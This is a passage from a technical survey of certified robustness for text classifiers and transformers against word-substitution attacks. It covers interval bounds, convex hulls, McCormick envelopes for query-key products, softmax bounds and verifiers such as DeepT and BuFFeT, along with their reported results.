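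Dong and colleagues compared defences based on the three shapes. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates a stored state, and attacked it with the genetic algorithm that Jia and colleagues had used. Accuracy on IMDB under this attack was 20.1% after training with balls, 64.7% with boxes and 79.0% with hulls. For a convolutional network (CNN) the figures were 36.7%, 75.0% and 78.2%. The box and hull models also differed in how they were trained, since the box models used certified training with IBP, while the hull models used gradient attacks and had no certificate. The ball's low accuracy is harder to attribute to the training method or a poor choice of radius, because the ball models also trained on gradient attacks and Dong and colleagues reported the best of several radii.

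Most points in the hull, such as the midpoint between two words, also don't correspond to any word. Dong and colleagues saw the effect of this in training. When the training attack could use any point in the hull, the CNN had 61.6% accuracy under a greedy substitution attack called PWWS. Accuracy rose to 75.7% when they added a penalty that pushed the training attack's weights towards a single word.

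### Why the first affine layer is exact

The empty space inside the hull does no harm as long as the function to bound is affine. For $v = \sum_j w_j v_j$,

$$a^{\top}v + b \;=\; \sum_j w_j\,(a^{\top}v_j + b) \;\leq\; \max_j\,(a^{\top}v_j + b),$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the values it averages. The maximum over the hull is therefore the value at some permitted word, and one pass over the candidates finds it. The same argument gives the minimum.

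Over a whole sentence, an affine function splits into one term per position:

$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} \Big( b + \sum_i a_i^{\top}\phi(\tilde{x}_i) \Big) \;=\; b + \sum_i \max_{w \in S(x,i)} a_i^{\top}\phi(w) .$$

For ten words with nine options each, 90 dot products are enough to find the exact maximum of a linear function over all 3.5 billion sentences. The box usually gives a looser bound. For example, if a word has $m$ one-hot candidates and the function adds up a vector's coordinates, the box gives an upper bound of $m$ instead of the true maximum of 1.

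This also helps at the end of linear bound propagation, where the margin has a lower bound that is affine in the word vectors. Xu and colleagues minimise that bound exactly over real sentences with at most $\delta$ substitutions. They use dynamic programming, which builds a large solution from solutions to smaller problems. Let $g_{i,j}$ be the lowest value that the first $i$ words can contribute, together with the constant, when $j$ of them have changed. Then

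$$g_{i,j} = \min\Big\{ g_{i-1,j} + a_i^{\top}\phi(x_i),\;\; g_{i-1,j-1} + \min_{w \in S(x,i),\, w \neq x_i} a_i^{\top}\phi(w) \Big\} .$$

The answer is the smallest $g_{n,j}$ with $j \leq \delta$. This step therefore adds no error from the discreteness of the words or the limit on changes. Any remaining error comes from the linear bounds on the operations in between.

### Where the precision goes after the first nonlinearity

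After the first nonlinearity, the empty space inside the hull can cause errors. Suppose a word has two permitted versions, whose embeddings are the single numbers −1 and 1, and the model is the small network of the last section,

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z).$$

Both words give $y = 1$. The hull is the interval from −1 to 1, over which IBP gives a range of 0 to 2.

Linear bounds bring the upper limit down to 1, as before, but they cannot correct the lower limit. At $z=0$, where there is no word, the network really does output 0, so no sound bound over the hull can rule that value out. To remove this error, a verifier has to use the fact that the input is one word or the other, for example by splitting the problem into one case per word. With ten positions, splitting completely brings back all $9^{10}$ cases. (Relaxations that keep the simplex weights in the problem beyond the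 first layer can remove some of the interval error at a higher cost; a later section covers them.)

### Certified training when every word may change

Jia and colleagues drew their boxes after the model's first layer, which passes each pre-trained 300-dimensional word vector through a learned affine map and a ReLU. They computed the layer's output for every candidate word separately and drew the box around those outputs, so each coordinate's range at that point is exact. With the standard schedule, this setup reached 72.5% certified accuracy on the development reviews. When they drew the box around the pre-trained vectors instead, or left out the extra layer, no CNN exceeded 52.2%.

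The extra layer also lets training move the word vectors so that a box fits each word and its substitutes more tightly. After adjusting for scale, the box around the transformed vectors was narrower than the box around the original ones for 78.2% of words with substitutes with certified training, compared with only 54.5% with normal training.

The training loss is a weighted average,

$$(1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{loss}(x) + \kappa\,u(x),$$

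where $u(x)$ is the upper bound that IBP gives for the worst-case loss. Training starts with every box shrunk to the original word and $\kappa = 0$. Over the first 20 to 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, the boxes grow to full size and $\kappa$ rises to 0.8 for IMDB or 0.5 for the second task. Training then continues until certified accuracy on the development set stops improving. Each epoch takes two to four times as long as a normal one.

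Jia and colleagues conclude that growing the boxes slowly is important. When they used full boxes from the start, certified accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for the CNN and from 62.5% to 43.7% for the LSTM. But when they also fixed $\kappa$ at its final value from the start, the LSTM reached 62.0%, almost as high as with the full schedule. How box size and $\kappa$ interact seems to matter more than the schedule itself.

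The second task, SNLI, gives the model two sentences and asks whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker may change only the second sentence. Besides a CNN and an LSTM, Jia and colleagues trained bag-of-words models, which add or average the word vectors and ignore word order, and a small attention model that compares the words of the two sentences. The table gives the results of certified training. Most of the figures for unaltered text come from Dong and colleagues, who compared their defence with the same models.

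| Task and model | Accuracy on unaltered text | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | not reported | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| IMDB, CNN | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 76.8% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 79.4% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention model | 77.1% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

On IMDB, only the CNN beats the 71.3% that Dong and colleagues reached by merging synonyms, and only by three points. The comparison is rough because the models may differ, but it suggests that much of this robustness comes from ignoring differences between similar words. The CNN is more accurate on unaltered reviews, though (81% against 71.3%).

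On SNLI, certified training gave only three points more accuracy under attack than adding random substitutions to the training data. SNLI sentences are much shorter than film reviews, so random samples cover more of the possible changes. The main benefit of certified training was the proof of robustness. The attention model trained with random substitutions had 70.8% accuracy under attack, but IBP could certify only 1.4%.

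Training used the full lists of substitutions, but in the tests a language model removed those that made the surrounding text too improbable. The certified figures therefore apply to the filtered lists. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues also deleted every word outside the vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors. Otherwise, a model could have been certified simply by relying on those words, which an attacker could never replace.

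Certified training also changed how the remaining errors arose. The genetic attack could often fool the normally trained CNN by changing many words together, but it either fooled the certifiably trained CNN after changing a couple of words or failed altogether.

The same kind of word list is still in use. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) allow eight neighbours per word in *S-GBT* and include IBP among their baselines. On Yahoo! Answers, a ten-topic question classification task, IBP training lowered a CNN's accuracy on unaltered text from 72.6% to 63.1% and an LSTM's from 74.7% to 54.3%. Their own method penalises steep and strongly curved model outputs. They claim 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a CNN that classifies only 63.3% of unaltered questions correctly. That figure is the model's accuracy under one attack on questions it had already classified correctly, so it doesn't measure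 how many questions have a proof of robustness.

### A limit on the number of substitutions

A box for every position contains sentences in which every word has changed. If an attacker can make only a few changes, such a box is much too large. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, built a region for this case. Let $x_0$ be the vector of the whole original sentence, with its word vectors placed end to end, and let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the vectors of all sentences that differ from it by one substitution. For a single change, the region is the hull of these $M+1$ points. For up to $\delta$ changes, they move every $p_m$ away from $x_0$ by a factor of $\delta$:

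$$z_m = x_0 + \delta\,(p_m - x_0).$$

The hull of $x_0$ and the points $z_m$ contains every permitted sentence. A sentence with $k \leq \delta$ substitutions $m_1, \dots, m_k$ has the vector

$$x_0 + \sum_{r=1}^{k} (p_{m_r} - x_0) \;=\; \Big(1 - \frac{k}{\delta}\Big)x_0 + \sum_{r=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\delta}\, z_{m_r},$$

and the weights on the right are non-negative and add up to one. For ten words with eight substitutes each and $\delta = 3$, the region has 81 corners instead of 64,401 sentences. Huang and colleagues pass each corner through the first layer, take the lowest and highest value of every unit, and use ordinary IBP from there on.

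The first layer's range is exact over this region, but with more than one change the region is larger than the set of sentences. Its corners contain word vectors up to $\delta$ times as far from the original as any real substitute. Suppose $\delta = 3$ and the best substitutions at three positions raise a score by 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, while the rest have no effect. Three changes can then raise the score by at most 1.3, but the scaled region gives a bound of $3 \times 1.0 = 3.0$. If the best substitution at each of the ten positions instead raises the score by 0.5, the scaled region gives the exact maximum of 1.5, while a separate hull for each position gives 5.0. The scaled region therefore works best when many words matter about equally.

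IBP also doesn't enforce the limit on the number of substitutions after the first layer. In a 40-word sentence, a convolution of width five has 36 windows, and three substitutions can affect at most 15 of them. The intervals still allow all 36 windows to take their worst values at the same time.

Huang and colleagues tested models on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and AG News items in four categories. In one experiment the attacker could replace words with synonyms from a paraphrase database, and in the others it could replace characters with neighbours on an American keyboard. The models had one convolutional layer with 100 filters, average pooling and one to three further layers. The researchers trained them with $\delta = 3$, using a weighted average of the ordinary loss and a worst-case bound, with the weight of the bound rising from 0 to 0.75.

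The sets were small enough to test exhaustively, so the true robust accuracy is known, although one SST sentence had 1,436,026 versions with up to three typos. The table gives this accuracy for up to three changes on SST and two on AG News. Adversarial training used examples found by HotFlip.

| Task | Training | Unaltered text | Under HotFlip | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typos | Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
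| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, synonyms | Normal | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | Certified | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, typos | Normal | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | Certified | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The model adversarially trained against typos on SST had 74.9% accuracy under the HotFlip attack, but its true robust accuracy was only 25.8%. For instance, exhaustive testing found that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" could flip a prediction that HotFlip had failed to flip. Certified training removed this weakness but lowered accuracy on unaltered text by about five points. The case for certified training is weaker for synonyms, where it gained 1.9 points of true robust accuracy over adversarial training and lost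 3.3 points on unaltered text. The synonym sets also had at most 5,136 sentences each, few enough for a program to check every one.

For the certifiably trained typo models, IBP proved nearly as many examples robust as exhaustive testing did, but its bounds were very loose for other models. Huang and colleagues suspected that the substitutes lay too far apart in the embedding space, so they repeated the synonym experiment with counter-fitted vectors as the model's input. The share of examples that IBP could certify rose by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain for a normally trained model and a single substitution. Part of the looseness therefore comes from the embeddings rather than the discreteness of words, although intervals would still be wider for models with more layers.

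### Insertions and deletions

All these regions are valid only if the text keeps its length. If an attacker deletes the first word of "a truly good film", "truly" moves to position 1, "good" to position 2 and "film" to position 3. This one edit changes the vector at every position, although it adds no new words. If each position has its own list of allowed words, covering the deletion means adding the next word of the original text to each list. The hulls or boxes would then also contain sentences such as "truly truly film film", which no single deletion can produce. An insertion moves the later words one position further along and adds a word that might come from anywhere in the vocabulary.

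Adding a blank with a zero vector to each word's list of substitutes would represent deletions while keeping the text's length fixed. This works for a model that only sums its word vectors, because deleting a word has the same effect as replacing its vector with zero. A convolution or a transformer, however, gives different results depending on whether the word is replaced with a blank or removed so that later words move up.

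*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) notes that earlier verifiers covered only replacements because IBP needs an input of fixed length. Bouri and colleagues still leave deletions to future work. Certificates that cover changes in length use other methods, such as bounding how much one edit can change the output or, in *RS-Del* (2023), taking votes over randomly shortened copies of the text.

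## Bounding the product of queries and keys

The score of a query with coordinates $q_h$ and a key with coordinates $k_h$ is a sum of products and, unlike in a linear layer, both factors of each product can depend on the input:

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{h=1}^{d_k} q_h k_h .$$

If a key coordinate is fixed at 0.5 and the query coordinate $q$ lies in $[-1,1]$, their product is $0.5q$, which is linear, so a verifier can represent it exactly. If the key coordinate $k$ can also take any value in $[-1,1]$, the graph of $qk$ is a saddle, and no plane matches it.

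To see how far from linear the product is, write each factor as the midpoint of its range plus a deviation:

$$(q_0 + \delta_q)(k_0 + \delta_k) = q_0k_0 + k_0\delta_q + q_0\delta_k + \delta_q\delta_k .$$

Every term except the last is affine. If neither factor moves more than $r$ from its midpoint, the last term is at most $r^2$ in size. For $r = 0.1$ that is 0.01, a fifth of the triangle relaxation's largest error for a ReLU over the same range. A single product therefore adds little error while the ranges are narrow. But the error quadruples when the ranges double, and attention has many products.

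In the first layer, few attention scores multiply a varying query by a varying key. A 32-word sentence gives each head 1,024 scores. If the attacker changes one word, 961 scores stay the same and 62 vary in only the query or only the key. Only the score of the changed position with itself varies in both. After that layer, the vector at every position depends on the changed word, so the query and key both vary in all 1,024 scores. With 64 coordinates per query, each head then has 65,536 products of two varying numbers.

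### Four planes around a saddle

Let $x$ lie in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$. Then $x-l_x$, $u_x-x$, $y-l_y$ and $u_y-y$ are all non-negative, and so is the product of any two of them. Multiplying out $(x-l_x)(y-l_y) \geq 0$ gives a lower bound on $xy$, and the other three combinations of an $x$ factor with a $y$ factor give another lower bound and two upper bounds:

$$\begin{aligned}
xy &\geq l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, & xy &\geq u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y,\\
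xy &\leq u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, & xy &\leq l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y .
\end{aligned}$$

These four planes form the McCormick envelope, which Garth McCormick published in 1976. They enclose the smallest convex set that contains the graph of $xy$ over the box. As with the triangle for a ReLU, no convex relaxation that handles each product separately can be tighter, given the same ranges.

Each plane touches the saddle along two adjacent edges of the box and is loosest at the corner that neither edge touches. If the half-widths of the two ranges are $r_x$ and $r_y$, the error there is $4r_xr_y$. Taking the lower of the two upper planes at each point reduces the largest error to $r_xr_y$, at the centre of the box.

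For $q$ and $k$ in $[-1,1]$, the envelope is

$$|q+k| - 1 \;\leq\; qk \;\leq\; 1 - |q-k| .$$

At the centre of the box, the product $qk$ is 0 but its upper envelope is 1. If $q$ and $k$ vary independently, this gap does not loosen the final range, because $qk$ reaches 1 at a corner of the box.

The upper envelope can be loose when the same word supplies both the query and the key, because it allows $q$ and $k$ to vary independently over a square, including pairs that no input can produce. For example, if the learned matrices make $k = -q$, the product is $-q^2$, whose maximum is 0, but the envelope becomes $1 - 2|q|$, whose maximum is 1. If a verifier keeps only the upper plane $1+q-k$, the bound becomes $1+2q$, which reaches 3, while plain interval arithmetic gives 1.

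These errors add up over coordinates. The original transformer uses queries and keys of 64 numbers. If each has half-width $r$, the envelope lies $r^2$ above the product at the centre in every coordinate, and the gap in the scaled score is

$$\frac{64\,r^2}{\sqrt{64}} = 8r^2 .$$

The overestimate is 0.08 for $r = 0.1$ and 2 for $r = 0.5$. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so an overestimate of 2 multiplies a token's unnormalised weight by about 7.4.

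The box also allows all 64 coordinates to move by $r$ at once. If the query and the key can each move only a total Euclidean distance of $r$, the non-linear part of the scaled score is at most $r^2/8$, which is 64 times smaller. Much of the looseness can therefore come from giving each coordinate of the queries and keys its own range. Verifiers use somewhat loose bounds because finding the exact maximum of such a score can be NP-hard, as a later section explains.

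### One plane on each side

Keeping both upper planes for all 64 products would give $2^{64}$ different linear upper bounds on one score. Shi and colleagues therefore keep one plane per side and choose the one with the smallest average gap over the box.

The best plane must touch the saddle somewhere, or it could be moved closer. The gap between a plane and the saddle is smallest at a corner of the box, so only the four corners need checking. This led Shi and colleagues to the two McCormick planes on each side, which tie, with an average gap of $r_xr_y$. They took the pair

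$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\leq\; xy \;\leq\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y .$$

Using both planes on a side would have cut the average gap to a third of its size. But the chosen pair has a closed formula that takes constant time per product. An earlier verifier for recurrent networks had to search for its planes by gradient descent.

### Keeping the cost down across positions

The other difficulty is the number of positions, since attention makes each position depend on all the others. A fully backward pass like CROWN's must therefore keep a matrix of coefficients for each pair of positions and each pair of sub-layers, which is on the order of $m^2n^2$ matrices for $n$ positions and $m$ sub-layers.

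Shi and colleagues avoid most of this by passing bounds forwards through attention and backwards everywhere else. When the program reaches an attention layer, it has linear lower and upper bounds on each query, key and value in terms of the changed words' embeddings. It substitutes these into the planes, choosing the lower or upper bound by the sign of each coefficient, as CROWN does. Summing over the coordinates gives a linear bound on the score in terms of the changed embeddings alone. The program then carries the bounds through the softmax and the weighted sum of values, and stores the result.

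For later layers, the program works backwards only as far as the nearest attention layer, where it inserts the stored bounds and goes straight to the input. The other sub-layers treat each position separately, so the number of matrices falls to the order of $m^2n$. The saving is largest when few words change, because the stored matrices grow with the number of changed words.

Passing bounds forwards takes less computation than passing them backwards but gives looser bounds. A forward pass combines errors using the absolute values of the weights, while a backward pass keeps their signs, so some errors cancel. Shi and colleagues compared forward, backward and combined passes on small transformers trained on Yelp reviews. They measured the certified radius, the largest Euclidean distance that one word's embedding could provably move without changing the prediction. A fully forward pass certified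 an average radius of 0.599 in 12 seconds, and a fully backward pass certified 0.947 in 140 seconds. Combining the two certified 0.946 in 26 seconds.

The main experiments used larger models with four heads and up to three layers. The table gives average radii for one changed word, taken over every position in ten test sentences per model. For comparison, Shi and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that changed the prediction.

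| Data | Layers | Certified by IBP | Certified by Shi and colleagues | Distance to nearest word that flips the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

IBP is useless here because its certified radius shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each added layer. The linear bounds hold up far better, although on Yelp their radius falls from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction. Loose bounds may not explain all of that shortfall. Points between words may flip the prediction well before any real word does, so the true radius could be much smaller than the last column suggests.

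The models were also easier to verify than ordinary transformers because Shi and colleagues had removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation. With standard normalisation, the average certified radius for the one-layer Yelp model was only about 0.1% of the distance to the nearest word that flipped the prediction. Removing the division lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. They didn't try pre-trained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

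### Zonotopes that remember shared causes

Intervals forget that two numbers may depend on the same word. A zonotope keeps track of this by writing every number in a layer as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms. Singh, Gehr and colleagues had used zonotopes to verify feed-forward and convolutional networks in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, extended the idea to attention in a verifier called DeepT. Their multi-norm zonotope has two kinds of noise:

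$$z = c + \sum_i a_i\varphi_i + \sum_j b_j\varepsilon_j, \qquad \|\varphi\|_p \leq 1, \quad \varepsilon_j \in [-1,1].$$

The $\varphi_i$ describe the attacker's change and share a limit on their total size, while each $\varepsilon_j$ varies independently. An ordinary zonotope has only the $\varepsilon_j$, so it must enclose a Euclidean ball in a larger shape with flat faces.

Affine layers are exact in this form because they only rescale and add coefficients. Multiplying two zonotopes gives an affine part plus products of noise terms. The verifier encloses those products in an interval, which it represents by a new noise term. It can narrow the interval by using the noise terms that the factors share. If $q = \varepsilon_1$ and $k = -\varepsilon_1$, the product is $-\varepsilon_1^2$. Since a square cannot be negative, a rule for squares gives the exact maximum of 0, while the McCormick envelope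 allows 1. The shared limit on $\varphi$ also helps. If a query and a key can each move only a distance $r$ in total, the verifier can bound the non-linear part of their dot product by $r^2$, while separate ranges for 64 coordinates would allow $64r^2$.

Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. They also certified transformers against synonym attacks on long texts in which every word could change, where testing every version would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. But Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT is no tighter than the backward method of Shi and colleagues, only notably more efficient. Both statements can be true if the 28-fold gain is over the faster combined method, whose forward steps may loosen the bounds much more in deep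 networks than in the small test above. The 28-fold figure is therefore weak evidence that zonotopes give tighter bounds than planes when computing time is not limited.

### Adjusting the planes to the property

Shi and colleagues chose the plane with the smallest average gap. Huang, Wei and colleagues mainly object that a proof depends on the gap at the worst input. That input isn't known in advance, so they give each plane adjustable parameters and use an optimiser to search for the values that best prove the property being verified.

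They propose two families of planes. The simpler one mixes the two McCormick planes on each side. The average gap of a mixture is the average of the two gaps, so every mixture is as good as the original planes by the criterion of Shi and colleagues. For $q$ and $k$ in $[-1,1]$, the upper planes are

$$(1-\alpha)(1+q-k) + \alpha(1-q+k) \;=\; 1 + (1-2\alpha)(q-k), \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1 .$$

In the example with $k=-q$, each original plane gives an upper bound of 3. Setting $\alpha = \tfrac12$ gives the constant plane 1, so the bound falls to 1. No other mixture does better, although the true maximum is 0.

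The other family starts from a curved bound. On the same box, Huang, Wei and colleagues use

$$qk \;\leq\; 1 - \frac{(q-k)^2}{2} .$$

The right-hand side is concave, so every plane tangent to it is also a valid upper bound, and the optimiser chooses the point of contact. The curved bound has an average gap of 2/3, compared with 1 for a McCormick plane, but a tangent plane loses this advantage, because some mixture of the McCormick planes is always at least as tight everywhere on the box. If tangent planes work better in practice, it must be for another reason, perhaps because the optimisation is easier.

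Huang, Wei and colleagues report that their approach verified 85% of the instances that existing methods could not. They also found that it gave tighter ranges than the earlier planes, and that the difference grew with network depth.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrived at the same mixtures by another route. Their method, BuFFeT, starts from the lower of the two upper planes $U_1$ and $U_2$, which one can write with a ReLU:

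$$\min(U_1,U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1-U_2).$$

Replacing the ReLU by its usual lower line, $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, can only raise the right-hand side, so the result is a valid upper bound and is also linear:

$$U_1 - \alpha(U_1-U_2) = (1-\alpha)U_1 + \alpha U_2 .$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the plane of Shi and colleagues, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the other plane. The lower planes work the same way. With this derivation, methods for choosing ReLU slopes also apply to products.

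Liu and colleagues tried two of them. The optimised version, o-BuFFeT, works like α-CROWN. It computes a lower bound $\underline{m}$ on the margin, adjusts all the slopes with the Adam optimiser to reduce $\log(1+e^{-\underline{m}})$, and stops as soon as $\underline{m}$ is positive. Even a poor search cannot produce a false proof, though it can waste time.

r-BuFFeT, the version that takes less computation, sets each slope to 0 or 1 by the rule that CROWN uses for ReLUs. Here the rule depends on whether $U_1-U_2$ can go further above zero or below it. But over the box, $U_1-U_2$ always ranges from $-4r_qr_k$ to $4r_qr_k$, where $r_q$ and $r_k$ are the half-widths of the two ranges, so the rule favors neither plane. Any gain must come from tighter bounds on the difference or from how the program breaks ties.

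Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten models, five trained on SST and five on Yelp. For each dataset, they used transformers with one, two, three and six layers, and TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained model with four layers. They ran 140 tasks on each model, 1,400 in all. Each task allowed one word's embedding to change, and the program searched for the largest radius it could certify, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the embedding's coordinates. The baseline was the combined method of Shi and colleagues.

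With one layer, the new planes made almost no difference on SST and only a slight one on Yelp. With six layers, o-BuFFeT certified radii up to 3.6 times the baseline's, and r-BuFFeT up to 1.8 times. For TinyBERT, the highest ratio was about 2.7. These figures come from the most favourable tasks and are not averages, although o-BuFFeT did worse than the baseline in only one task. This pattern fits the count of products at the start of this section. With one layer and one changed word, only one score per head multiplies two varying vectors, so a better choice of plane can improve the bounds only a little.

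The optimisation is slow. On the six-layer SST model, finding the largest radius took an average of 11 seconds with the baseline, 13 seconds with r-BuFFeT and 16 minutes with o-BuFFeT. Across all models, o-BuFFeT took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long as the baseline.

Liu and colleagues also compared the lower bounds on the margin in a small test at a fixed radius on the three-layer SST model. Optimising the planes improved the bound by only 0.46% on average, while a tighter bound on the softmax improved it by 1.18%, and the two together improved it by 1.61%. This suggests that the query-key products are not always the main source of looseness in attention. The result is consistent with the large gains in radius, since this model had half as many layers and the error from the products shrinks quickly at small radii.

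## Bounding the softmax and the weighted sum of values

After bounding the attention scores, a verifier must propagate those bounds through the softmax and the weighted sum of values. Suppose one position attends to $K$ keys, with scores $s_j \in [l_j,u_j]$ and softmax weights $a_j$, and let the scalar $v_j$ be what key $j$'s value vector contributes to the margin. The verifier must then bound $\sum_j a_jv_j$.

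### An interval for each weight

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{s_j}$ gives

$$a_j = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{i \neq j} e^{s_i-s_j}} .$$

A weight therefore rises with its own score and falls when any other score rises. It is smallest when its own score is at the lower limit and all the others are at their upper limits, and largest in the opposite case:

$$\underline{a}_j = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{i \neq j} e^{u_i-l_j}}, \qquad \overline{a}_j = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{i \neq j} e^{l_i-u_j}} .$$

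These limits are exact if the scores vary independently. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the verifier can bound the differences $s_i-s_j$ directly, it can put those bounds into the formulas and may get a narrower interval. This helps when the same word raises both scores.

Uncertain scores have little effect on the attention weights when one key dominates. With ten keys, if the lowest possible score of one key is at least 5 above the highest possible score of any other, its weight is at least 0.94. When several keys compete, the intervals on the weights widen quickly. Ataei proves that if no score interval is wider than $\Delta$, a weight can differ from its value at the interval midpoints by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta}$, but this factor is 7.4 for $\Delta = 2$.

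### Why the weights must sum to one

Suppose three keys have values 0, 1 and 2, and each score can be anything from −1 to 1. Each weight then lies between 0.063 and 0.787. Bounding the three terms separately gives a lower bound of

$$0.063 \times (0+1+2) \approx 0.190$$

and an upper bound of 2.361. But an average of 0, 1 and 2 cannot exceed 2. The separate intervals allow all three weights to be 0.787 at once, or all three to be 0.063, although real weights always sum to one.

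The error also depends on the general level of the values. Adding 10 to every value raises the true output by exactly 10, but raises the separate lower bound only from 0.190 to about 2.1.

Adding the constraint $\sum_j a_j = 1$ turns the bound into a small linear program. A greedy procedure minimises the output by starting every weight at its lower limit, then giving the remaining weight to the keys with the lowest values first, filling each up to its upper limit. In the example, this gives weights of 0.787, 0.150 and 0.063, and the lower bound rises to 0.276. Ataei proves that a similar procedure also solves a version of the program with one more constraint, and his implementation took 1.4 seconds for a million keys.

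A verifier can get the same result by subtracting a constant $t$ from the values first. Because the weights sum to one,

$$\sum_j a_jv_j = t + \sum_j a_j(v_j-t).$$

Using separate intervals on the right-hand side gives a valid bound for every $t$, another case of weak duality. With $t=1$ the bound is $1 - 0.787 + 0.063 = 0.276$, which equals the linear program's bound. According to Wei and colleagues, Bonaert and colleagues enforced the sum constraint in their zonotope verifier, but Shi and colleagues did not.

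Even 0.276 is too low. The first weight can reach 0.787 only when both other scores are −1, and then the other two weights are equal, so they cannot be 0.150 and 0.063.

### Curved bounds on a single weight

Interval bounds on the attention weights also discard how each weight depends on the input. Linear bound propagation keeps this dependence by bounding each weight with linear functions of the scores. Shi and colleagues built these functions in steps, with separate linear bounds for the exponentials and the reciprocal. The bounds for each step must hold over the whole range allowed by the previous step's bounds, so errors accumulate.

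The effect appears with only two keys. Let $d = s_2-s_1$ range from −2 to 2, so that the first weight is $a_1 = 1/(1+e^d)$. The lower line for $e^d$ falls to 0 at $d=-2$, where the true value is 0.135. The line for the reciprocal must then allow a weight of 1, although the true maximum is 0.881.

Wei and colleagues replaced the chains of lines with curves. To be usable in convex optimisation, an upper bound must be concave and a lower bound convex. They derived one upper bound by keeping the sum of exponentials exact and putting a straight line only over the reciprocal:

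$$a_1 \;\leq\; \overline{a}_1 + \underline{a}_1 - \overline{a}_1\underline{a}_1\Big(1+\sum_{i \neq 1} e^{s_i-s_1}\Big).$$

For another, they wrote the weight as $e^r$ with

$$r = -\log\Big(1+\sum_{i \neq 1} e^{s_i-s_1}\Big).$$

This $r$ is concave in the scores, so only the outer exponential needs a straight line above it. The table compares the upper bounds at $d=0$, where both keys have the same score. The first row uses a linear bound that combines the better parts of those by Shi et al. and Bonaert et al.

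| Upper bound on the first weight | Value at $d=0$ |
|---|---|
| Earlier linear bound | 0.912 |
| Constant limit $\overline{a}_1$ | 0.881 |
| Curve from the reciprocal | 0.790 |
| Curve from the logarithm | 0.665 |
| True weight | 0.500 |

In random tests where the weight tended to be small, Wei and colleagues found the linear bound looser by at least a factor of ten than the constant it was meant to improve on. They also prove that the logarithmic upper bound is never looser than the reciprocal one, which is never looser than the linear one. The same order holds for lower bounds with two keys, but with more keys neither the logarithmic nor the reciprocal bound is always tighter.

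Verifiers like CROWN cannot use curves directly, so Wei and colleagues took the plane that touches each curve at the midpoint of the score ranges. This approximates the whole softmax with a plane once, instead of approximating each step separately. They tested the planes on three image classifiers with attention, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and on a transformer that classifies SST-2 film reviews.

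| Model and radius | Certified with earlier linear bounds | Certified with the best new planes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, 6/256 | 61.2% | 76.4% |
| MNIST, medium, 6/256 | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| MNIST, large, 6/256 | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| SST-2, 0.02 | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| SST-2, 0.10 | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| SST-2, 0.16 | 26.4% | 28.2% |

The gains on text are small, at most 2.2 points at any radius tested. Perhaps other operations, such as the query-key products, cause most of the looseness in that model. Wei and colleagues left tighter bounds on these products to future work. The text radii limit changes to each coordinate of the embeddings and do not correspond to lists of words.

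### One plane for all the scores: GaLileo

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also avoids the chain of steps, by fitting a plane directly to a weight as a function of all the scores jointly. The softmax can curve either way in each score, so adapting the usual case-by-case rules could require up to $3^n$ cases for $n$ words. *GaLileo* avoids these cases by choosing the slope for each score separately.

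The lower plane equals the true weight at the corner of the score box where the weight is smallest. To set the plane's slope in each score, the method holds the other scores at that corner and uses either the tangent there or the line to the other end of the score's range, whichever is shallower. The upper plane is built the same way from the corner where the weight is largest.

But the formulas as printed do not always give valid bounds. Take two keys with $s_1 \in [0,4]$ and $s_2 \in [-4,0]$. The smallest value of the first weight is 0.5, at $s_1=s_2=0$, and the formulas give the lower plane

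$$0.5 + 0.1205\,(s_1-s_2).$$

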